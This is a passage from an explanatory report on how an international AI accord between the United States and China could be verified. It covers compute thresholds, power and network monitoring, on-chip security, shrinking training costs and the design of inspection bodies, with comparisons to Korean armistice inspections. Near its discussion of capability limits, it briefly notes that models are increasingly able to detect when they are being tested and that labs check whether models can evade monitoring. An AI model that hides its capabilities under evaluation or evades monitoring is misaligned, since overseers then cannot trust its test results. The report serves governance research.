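If the accord's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a site barely large enough to detect would take most of a year to reach it, which gives monitors time to notice, and much smaller sites would be too slow to be useful. If the threshold is 10²⁴, a site that satellites may well miss can pass it in a month. The draft therefore requires every group of more than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues admit that this will be hard to enforce. They think intelligence services could probably locate sites of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

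They also consider phasing in the declarations. Governments might declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, which would give inspectors time to prepare for the smaller sites. But a government intending to cheat would also have more time to hide its chips.

The reference case does not ban any training runs, so its negotiators could set a threshold that monitors can enforce, near 10²⁶ FLOP. They would eventually have to lower it, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability.

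### What inspectors can see inside a declared facility

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), monitoring a declared facility involves checking whether the chips did the work the operator declared and whether they did anything else. A government could declare some work truthfully and still use spare chips for a secret training run.

Inspectors and cameras are the most familiar means of checking. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. In a data centre, inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and confirm that a machine is switched off. But they could not tell by looking at a working chip whether it was training a new model or answering a customer's question.

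Most technical proposals for AI monitoring try to give inspectors a record of activity without relying on the host's goodwill. The NNSC's team could not obtain a comparable record, the aviation log, at Uiju airfield.

### Measuring power

Every operation uses electricity, so a sensor on the power supply is one way to check a chip from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports an experiment that clamped a sensor to the supply of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The operator declares what the chip will do, in this case run a finished model or stand idle. Software learns what the current looks like during that work and raises an alarm when the current doesn't match.

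The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways, although it had seen no examples of training, disguised or not. In a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. In two earlier tests in 2026, software learned to recognise training from labelled examples. It reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but its detection rate fell as low as 43 per cent against some disguises it had not seen before.

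These are good results for a method that does not rely on the operator's own software. However, they come from a single chip running a very small model, and nobody adapted the disguises to defeat this detector. An alarm also shows only that the work differed from the declaration. The detector raised almost continuous alarms during ordinary computing unrelated to AI.

False alarms could also be a practical problem. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would set off more than 1,100 alarms an hour, and inspectors would need a way to decide which to investigate.

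The greatest weakness is the reference recording the software learns from. If an operator secretly runs some training during the recording, the monitor can miss later training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording, repeat it over several sessions and test the monitor with known training.

Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computing a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that when an operator tries to deceive the meter, power measurements alone set only a weak limit on hidden work, because the energy needed for one operation varies. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under strict conditions, the amount that might remain hidden fell to about 6 per cent of the machine's capacity.

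A six per cent error matters little at a small site, but at one with 100,000 chips of the kind in the example above, it would be enough for 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days. The largest declared facilities would therefore need other checks as well.

### Recording what goes in and out

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so monitors can also watch the network with taps, devices that copy or record the data passing through a cable. They could also limit the speed of the cables. According to Scher and colleagues, training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. With slow cables, a facility could keep serving its customers, but large-scale training would be impractical, at least until developers found methods that needed less communication.

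*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every line between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would compute a hash of all data going in or out. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data are. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. The operator would keep the original data and have to produce any part of it on request.

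Inspectors would not need to check everything. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and they check *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who check 3,200 records at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the facility handles. By contrast, the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission's teams in North Korea could check only announced shipments.

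The gateway is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of a secret training run out of the building over the monitored lines. It would not stop the run itself, and it depends on other inspectors to make sure there are no other lines. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not a working device. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

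Taps between the chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues warn that capturing all the traffic there would mean redesigning equipment that manufacturers build closely around their chips. Taps further from the chips are easier to add but capture less of the traffic.

### Re-running the work in a jointly trusted data centre

A fingerprint shows that nobody has changed a record, but not whether the record describes the work the chips did. To check that, someone has to repeat part of the computation. No AI company would hand its code and models to a rival government, so several researchers have proposed repeating it in a data centre that both sides trust.

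Harack and colleagues describe a scheme with two parts. Data centres would contain simple hardware built only for verification, and a separate, mutually verified data centre would run checks that keep the underlying data private. Combined with the proposals of Baker and Cankaya, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares a training run and stores its code, its data and copies of the model at several stages.
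2. Monitors receive fingerprints of these records.
3. They choose some segments of the run at random, and the operator brings the original records to the joint data centre.
4. Computers there confirm that the records match the fingerprints, repeat the segments and compare the results.
5. Only an agreed answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

Each side would control the part of the facility that matters most to it. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies, guards and operates the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected side supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the facility, to protect its secrets.

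Re-running the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time, so the comparison has to allow some error, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could invent plausible records for work that its chips never did. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch this, but these tests are still incomplete.

Engineers have started to build parts of such a system, though no two governments have a joint data centre for this purpose. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that re-runs computations on a rack of H200s with network taps. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures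 as well as its successes, so the test is more convincing than a company's own demonstration.

### Security features inside the chip

Inspectors could also get information from the chips themselves. Some AI chips already have features that protect data during a computation and produce a signed statement of which program ran. The UK AI Security Institute used such features in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on a model. In principle, these features would give inspectors the clearest view, because with every other method they have to infer from outside what a chip is doing.

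They are also the easiest to distrust. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with little money have broken similar protections made by leading companies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware after they have sold the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. In an accord between the United States and China, each side would also have to rely on chips that the other side or its suppliers might have designed with a hidden weakness.

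*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are available now. The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, including secure meters inside the chip, are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could defeat them.

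Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, most chips would not have them until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An accord signed before then would have to rely mainly on equipment that monitors can add from outside.

### Asking the staff

Governments could start using human sources almost at once. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, regular interviews with employees and continued work by national intelligence agencies. They expect all three to help with hidden sites as well as declared ones. For instance, a government would need technicians to tamper with a power sensor, and any of them might reveal it.

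Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. It would be difficult for so many people to keep a secret, but a government could use a smaller, carefully vetted group. AI is also doing more of the work of building AI, so future projects may need fewer people.

Interviews are hard to judge as evidence, as the NNSC's teams found in the prison camps. An employee's statement would be most useful if it led inspectors to something they could check, such as an undeclared building or missing chips.

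### When the checks are not good enough

Under the draft agreement, if monitors cannot verify what chips are used for, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten also regard a complete shutdown as the only reliable option if everything else leaves doubt. A shutdown needs no new technology, but it would be extremely expensive for companies whose business depends on those chips.

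The reference case has no such rule. If it came into force with the tools available in December 2026, its monitors could count chips in declared facilities and find most large sites that nobody had deliberately hidden. They would be much less sure what the chips were being used for. That may be acceptable in an accord that only requires governments to declare their largest training runs, but it is a weak basis for a ban.

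The draft would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and use more automated checks there instead. Scher and colleagues include this to make the agreement acceptable to armies and intelligence services. Monitors would therefore depend most on unproven technology in the places where each government would most suspect the other of cheating.

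Some researchers in both countries want to develop that technology together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss methods based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They say these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and they consider how the two countries could do that work in a way both trust. Joint development would help because neither government is likely to accept a sensor in its data centres that only the other has examined.

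## Why is a limit on computing harder to hold steady than a limit on troops and weapons?

The armistice limited things whose military value changed slowly. An infantry company that landed at Pusan in 1955 could do roughly what the company it relieved could, so a count of soldiers meant much the same from one year to the next. But AI developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of computing operations, so a threshold that covers every leading model this year may miss equally capable ones next year.

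A compute threshold becomes looser over time, and it can stop working even while both governments obey it. Paragraph 13(d) of the armistice had the opposite weakness, because it became tighter as factories stopped making the weapons it permitted.

### How quickly a threshold erodes

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when developers improve a model's design, its training data or the way they train it. Researchers usually measure the rise by how much less compute developers need each year to match an earlier model.

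Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the saving at about sixfold a year. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often become too easy within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale. They then related each model's position to its training compute with the equation

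*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is capability, *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168. The annual saving is *e* raised to the power 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 6.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The time a site with 10,000 H100-class chips needs to reach that capability would fall from 290 days to about 48 after one year and about 8 after two.

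The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because Ho and colleagues could estimate *k* from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. The three families give savings of about 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no saving) to 50. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the best methods, regardless of their scores, they estimated a ninefold saving, with a range of 3 to 40.

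Other estimates vary just as widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than in 2012 to match an early image-recognition model, an improvement of only about 1.7-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, and found savings of 16- to 60-fold a year. It forecasts savings of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

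A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the high figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. That is a good reason not to treat 60 as the normal pace of research. But an accord should measure the speed of catching up, because a government with a hidden site would probably be trying to match an existing model.

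The table shows what three of these rates would mean for inspectors by giving the smallest site that could match a 10²⁶-operation model within a year. Today that site would need about 7,900 chips.

| Annual saving | Source of the estimate | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Older estimate for 2012–2023, cited by MIRI | 2,600 | 880 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1,300 | 220 |
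| 20× | MIRI's forecast | 400 | 20 |

Even at threefold a year, the site falls below 1,000 chips within two years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre of that size uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The choice of estimate shifts the date at which satellites stop being useful by a year or two, but only the very lowest estimates suggest that they would stay useful for long.

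### The leading models are already below 10²⁶

The reference case's threshold of about 10²⁶ operations may already be too high, though it seemed sensible because monitors could plausibly enforce it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set new performance records. Anthropic would not have had to declare them under the reference case.

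The next day, in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for accords that rely on verifying compute, and pointed out that Anthropic's figure includes training after the main run. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the strongest Claude models to have used more, and that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying capabilities need. Nesov is right that an accord does not have to cover every good model. But negotiators who wanted to cover most of the 2026 Claude models would need a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁵, and a site with 10,000 chips could pass that in about a month.

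### Capability added after the main run

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

Two models can have almost the same loss and very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. The developers tested the models under different conditions, so small gaps mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large.

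Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and an accord can count it. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training after the main run. A site with 1,000 chips could perform that many operations in three days.

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by giving it more compute while it works, for instance to go through more intermediate steps before answering. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores often depend heavily on how much compute a model uses in this way. A limit on training doesn't restrict that use, so a government could respect every threshold and still gain by running its models for longer or running more of them at once.

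### Models can be copied

Each fighter North Korea smuggled in added only one aircraft to its force, and the next cost as much to build and was as hard to hide. A trained AI model, however, is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. One hidden training run can therefore supply as many copies as a government has chips to run them on, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

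Copying also makes a breach hard to undo. When the Chinese troops left North Korea in 1958, neutral officers could have counted them as they went. If a government promised to delete a forbidden model, inspectors could watch it erase one copy but could not show that no other copies existed.

A government also does not have to train the model itself. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement, thinks company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing one. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), he adds that smaller models can run on consumer hardware, where monitors would have great difficulty finding them.

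### The same chips do civilian and military work

Jet fighters had no civilian use, so the Korean limits cost neither side's businesses anything, and an undeclared fighter was a breach wherever it was found. The same AI chip can run a customer-service chatbot in the morning and train a military model in the afternoon, so counting chips is not enough to supervise a limit on computing.

An AI company can quickly switch much of its compute from one use to another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 19 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 64 per cent for research into more capable models. The company could swap those proportions, or swap them back, without moving any chips.

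### What counts as replacing a chip?

The reference case needs no replacement rule because it does not limit how many chips each country may own. An accord that capped the total would need one, but paragraph 13(d) would be a poor model because older chips would go out of production, as the F-51 had. If owners could instead replace old chips with new ones one for one, computing power would rise with every generation.

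Negotiators could convert each chip into an equivalent number of H100s, as the draft agreement does. An owner could then replace 10,000 H100s with only 2,500 chips that were each four times as fast. But a chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Developers can store each number in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8. Nesov writes that 8-bit work was usually twice as fast as 16-bit work on older chips. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, it is 4.4 times as fast. Rubin chips that matched an owner's old H100s on 16-bit work would therefore do more than twice as much 8-bit work.

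A workable rule would have to rate each chip by its best performance figure and include its memory and its connections to other chips. Monitors would at least be better placed than the NNSC, which paragraph 42(c) barred from examining secret designs. Scher suggests monitors could work out a chip's performance from its design files or by taking a finished chip apart.

### Change within months

The weapons limit in Korea became intolerable to the UNC after four years. AI can change much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

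gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had neglected pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once, so the gain does not mean that AI research suddenly became seven times faster. According to Radar Digital, capability scores did not speed up to the same extent. But delayed progress that arrives all at once is as much of a problem for an accord as faster research, because a threshold that looked safe in January could be out of date by summer.

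The Korean negotiators took just over two years to finish their text. If American and Chinese negotiators took as long and agreed on the threshold at the start, it would be at least 36 times too high when the accord took effect, assuming a sixfold change each year.

### What compute has in its favour

A tank hidden in a barn remains a usable weapon, but a hidden chip does nothing without power and cooling, and large groups of chips need a great deal of both. New chips also depend on scarce parts from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors tracked all new chips from those factories, they would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. In Korea, by contrast, new weapons could cross the northern border at any time.

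Unlike the fighter planes of the 1950s, chips can also have monitoring built in. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four include a kill switch and three include licences that a chip needs to keep working. Such controls act on each chip separately, so they would not weaken as the threshold fell, but engineers have not yet made them secure.

Limits on compute might also slow the erosion, because some new methods are worthwhile only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the idea by training older and newer designs at several scales. Scher's summary is that several of the most important advances depend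 on scale. Developers who could not make large runs would find it harder to discover such methods and would gain less from them.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. However, the model excludes by assumption the possibility that AI could accelerate its own development through software alone, which worries many supporters of an accord.

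The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much a company can do with restricted hardware. American export controls limited its access to the best chips, yet the final training run of its V3 model took only 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A site with 10,000 of the chips it used could supply those hours in under twelve days.

### A threshold that falls on a schedule

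Negotiators could offset the erosion by writing a schedule of reductions into the accord, for example dividing the threshold by six every year. Nobody updated paragraph 13(d) of the armistice while there was still time, but scheduled reductions would take effect unless both governments agreed to stop them.

The schedule could easily be wrong. After two years, a sixfold schedule would set the threshold four times too low if the true saving were threefold a year, and 11 times too high if it were twentyfold. Negotiators could instead tie the threshold to measured progress, but the measurements are not good enough to adjust it automatically. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of the cases where the speed had not changed.

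A falling threshold also makes violations harder to detect. If it started at 10²⁶ operations and fell sixfold a year, it would reach 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. Sites that satellites often miss could exceed that level. Proposed bans already differ by more than this hundredfold drop. The strictest that Koopmanschap and Barten list starts at 10²⁴ operations and the loosest at 10²⁷, a gap that progress at the sixfold rate would cover in less than four years.

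A schedule is still worth having, because it costs little and an interim accord may not need to last much longer than that.

### Limits on the total number of chips

A cap on all the AI chips in each country would not depend on how negotiators defined a training run. It would slow progress but not stop it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year without any increase in compute. Freezing compute would therefore have removed a little under half of the improvement, although the estimate for methods alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. A cap would also hurt every business that wanted more chips. Only two of the eight proposals include a cap on production.

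Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 per cent on the share of compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Chips no longer used for research could serve customers instead, which would lower the economic cost. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. By this rough guide, cutting research compute from 64 to 15 per cent of the total would reduce the speed of progress by about half. But a company that used AI to increase its research labour a little over threefold would regain its original speed.

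Parties can also disagree about what counts as "research". Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower rule that leaves room for safety work, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

The audit would begin with each company's own log of its computing. In a longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic audit could not withstand determined cheating, but think further checks could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. Between rival governments, a log written by the inspected side has the same weakness as the shipment lists at Manpo.

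### Limits based on capability

Because compute is only a stand-in for capability, an accord might limit capability directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods lower the loss, so they would not erode this kind of limit as they erode a compute threshold.

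A limit on pretraining loss would miss whatever happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It would also give the developers it constrains a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which brings its own safety problems. And loss depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, so figures from different companies are not comparable, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. An American and a Chinese company would first have to agree on a common test.

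Anthropic prefers testing finished models and checking whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models AI does. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. This approach comes closer to what an accord is meant to control, but evaluators can test a model only after someone has trained it, and only if the developer hands it over.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Scher adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that nobody can yet establish the most a model could do. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has crossed a limit, but a low score is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Scher would use tests mainly to spot unexplained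 gains that call for an investigation.

### Limits on research

The remaining option is to restrict the research that makes algorithms more efficient. The armistice had no such restriction and left both sides free to design better weapons.

A ban would have to cover data as well as algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published designs and data from each year. From 2019 to 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better designs improved it only 3.7-fold. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so the balance may differ in large models.

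Scher lists 28 measures that could help to verify a research ban. The table gives some of the main ones.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Governments pay and protect people who report secret projects | Projects that rely on AI researchers have few people to report them |
| Search warrants | An international judge approves searches of property and computers | States have never used the similar right in the Chemical Weapons Convention |
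| Interviews and lie detectors | Inspectors question researchers and officials | Scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening |
| Signed statements | Several employees from different divisions certify compliance | A competent cheat can arrange false ones |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full time inside AI companies | They see only declared companies |
| AI review of code | Software flags banned work without revealing the code | Developers may deceive it or keep code away from it |
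| Monitoring of model use | Software scans requests and answers for banned research | Users can disguise requests, and nearly all chips must be covered |
| Lists of approved models | Chips run only models that cannot do banned research | Nobody can yet prove that a model is unable to do it |

Some circumstances would help the inspectors. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. An American financial regulator's programme offers a good precedent for whistleblowing. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

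The experiments are much harder to find. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. One server can hold that many, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such group of chips in the world. Once AI can do nearly all of the research, whistleblowers and interviews will be of little use.

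Scher warns that governments could also use intrusive checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government that already monitors its scientists might accept such checks more readily than one whose courts protect private communications.

Inspecting the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods is one of the more promising measures. A secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would need a large, monitored cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors could detect the algorithm there. Inspection works only while hidden sites are too small to train a dangerous model. If the number of chips needed falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 7,900 chips running for a year to train today would take about 220 two years later, and the laboratory could train it without using a monitored cluster.

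## Who could inspect for both the United States and China, and how would they reach findings?

When two states have limited their weapons by treaty, they have nearly always sent their own inspectors to check each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspection 95 per cent of the time and institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time.

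The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, so a shared inspectorate is far simpler than arranging visits between 18,528 possible pairs. Its findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. An accord between the United States and China would avoid the coordination problem because it would have only two parties, but each government would still be inclined to call the other's accusations propaganda.

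These figures show what governments have accepted, not which inspectors were better at detecting cheating. Many of the bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95 per cent partly reflects how those two governments dealt with each other. The Korean armistice, which predates the period the database covers, was an exception because the northern side refused joint inspection teams.

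*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from the same database from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification rules were. The score combines six features, including how far inspectors can go and whether inspections happen automatically. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (58.7) and New START (56.8), which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and the INF Treaty (53.7), which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, scored 18.8. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry between the superpowers, which had the same reason and ability to demand strict checks. They chose the weights for the six features themselves, and the score measures only the written rules.

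The United States and China are less evenly matched in AI than the superpowers were in missiles. American private investment in AI reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the figure for China, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), although the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Two powers usually inspect each other directly, but the past record does not settle whether the United States and China should.

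### A disputed warehouse

Suppose the reference case is in force and American satellites photograph large new cooling units on a warehouse in western China. The building is not on China's register. The United States suspects it holds 10,000 AI chips, and China says it is a refrigerated army depot. What happens next depends on who may order a visit, who can block it and who writes the report. The same would be true if China accused the United States.

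### Neutrals nominated by each side

If the accord copied the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), Washington and Beijing would each nominate two countries. The United States could request an inspection without China's consent, as paragraph 28 of the armistice allowed. But the commission would still have to agree to send a team, and Beijing's two nominees could refuse, as Poland and Czechoslovakia at first did over Uiju airfield. If a team did go, its members might disagree about what they saw, with half reporting AI servers and half reporting refrigeration equipment.

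A fifth member would break the tie, but if the other four always voted with the side that nominated them, the fifth would decide every dispute alone, and both powers would put that country under heavy pressure. A panel of seven, with three members chosen jointly, would be harder to sway, because a power would have to win over two of the three. The two governments would need to agree on the joint members before the accord took effect, and to name someone who could fill a vacancy if they later disagreed. Otherwise either side could paralyse the panel by rejecting every candidate.

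Inspectors who disagree can also file separate reports, though the armistice gave these little weight. A better rule would separate observation from interpretation. Before leaving the warehouse, the whole team would sign a record of what it had counted, photographed and measured, and of every request the host had refused. Members who disagreed about what the record meant could attach their own assessments, and both governments would receive everything. At Uiju, where the members probably agreed on what they had seen, the MAC would at least have learned from such a record that the base commander had withheld the aviation log.

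### A professional secretariat

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs about a hundred inspectors, who work for it and not for their home governments. A council of 41 member states supervises them. According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, the council generally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority but needs a three-quarters majority to stop a challenge inspection of a suspected site.

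Under these rules the United States could request a visit to the warehouse, and China would need 31 of the 41 votes to prevent it. The secretariat's inspectors would write the report, and the council would decide how to respond. Both powers already accept this arrangement for chemical weapons. But no member has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how the rule would work in a serious dispute.

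Syria tested how the OPCW reaches findings. Its investigators concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the council then adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. If abstentions counted against it, the decision needed 28 votes, so it passed with one to spare.

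Syria's ally Russia could not veto the decision. FDD's *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo from a Washington think tank, finds that Russia had delayed the organisation's decisions since 2017 but failed to halt its work. The memo calls for tougher action against Russia, so its admission that the voting rules still worked is fairly persuasive. Most cases are less dramatic. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes responses ranging from informal clarification and technical help to council decisions that set specific targets.

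The IAEA also lets its own staff draw the conclusions. They compare what a government declares with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports, trade data and tips from other governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers this cross-checking the main reason the system works. But the agency reaches its conclusions about each country only about once a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations could start and finish in the suspected warehouse within that time, so an AI secretariat would have to work faster.

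The harder problem is who would supervise the accord. If the United States and China were the only members of the supervising council, either could block a decision, whereas a council of 41 can outvote one member. To avoid deadlock, they would have to bring in other governments and let them decide whether inspectors could enter American and Chinese data centres. The two countries might accept that arrangement for chemical plants but refuse it for their most valuable technology.

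### Direct mutual inspection

Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and neither group had to vote on its findings.

To inspect the warehouse, the United States would use one of the fixed number of visits the accord allowed each year. China could delay the team at the gate or cover some equipment, but it could block the visit only by openly breaking the accord, and the United States could then turn away the next Chinese team. The American inspectors and their Chinese escorts would write separate reports.

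That may be enough, since the accord is meant to reassure the two governments, and each is more likely to believe its own inspectors than anyone else's. Their findings are less useful for persuading others. In 1957 American officials were sure that North Korea was cheating but had no evidence that would convince their allies, and an American report on the warehouse might not convince others either. Direct inspection also puts a rival's officials inside sensitive buildings.

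### A mixed body

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines a professional staff with control by the United States and China. A technical body under a director-general coordinates the monitoring. Both countries sit on the executive council, which appoints the director-general and can veto the technical body's decisions. Each country also runs its own verification.

The United States could first raise its concern formally. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain the warehouse. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, but the council's consensus rule would let China block it. If China agreed to the inspection, it would have to open the warehouse within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, who would report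 to the council. The council would then decide, presumably also by consensus, whether China had broken the agreement, so China could block that finding too.

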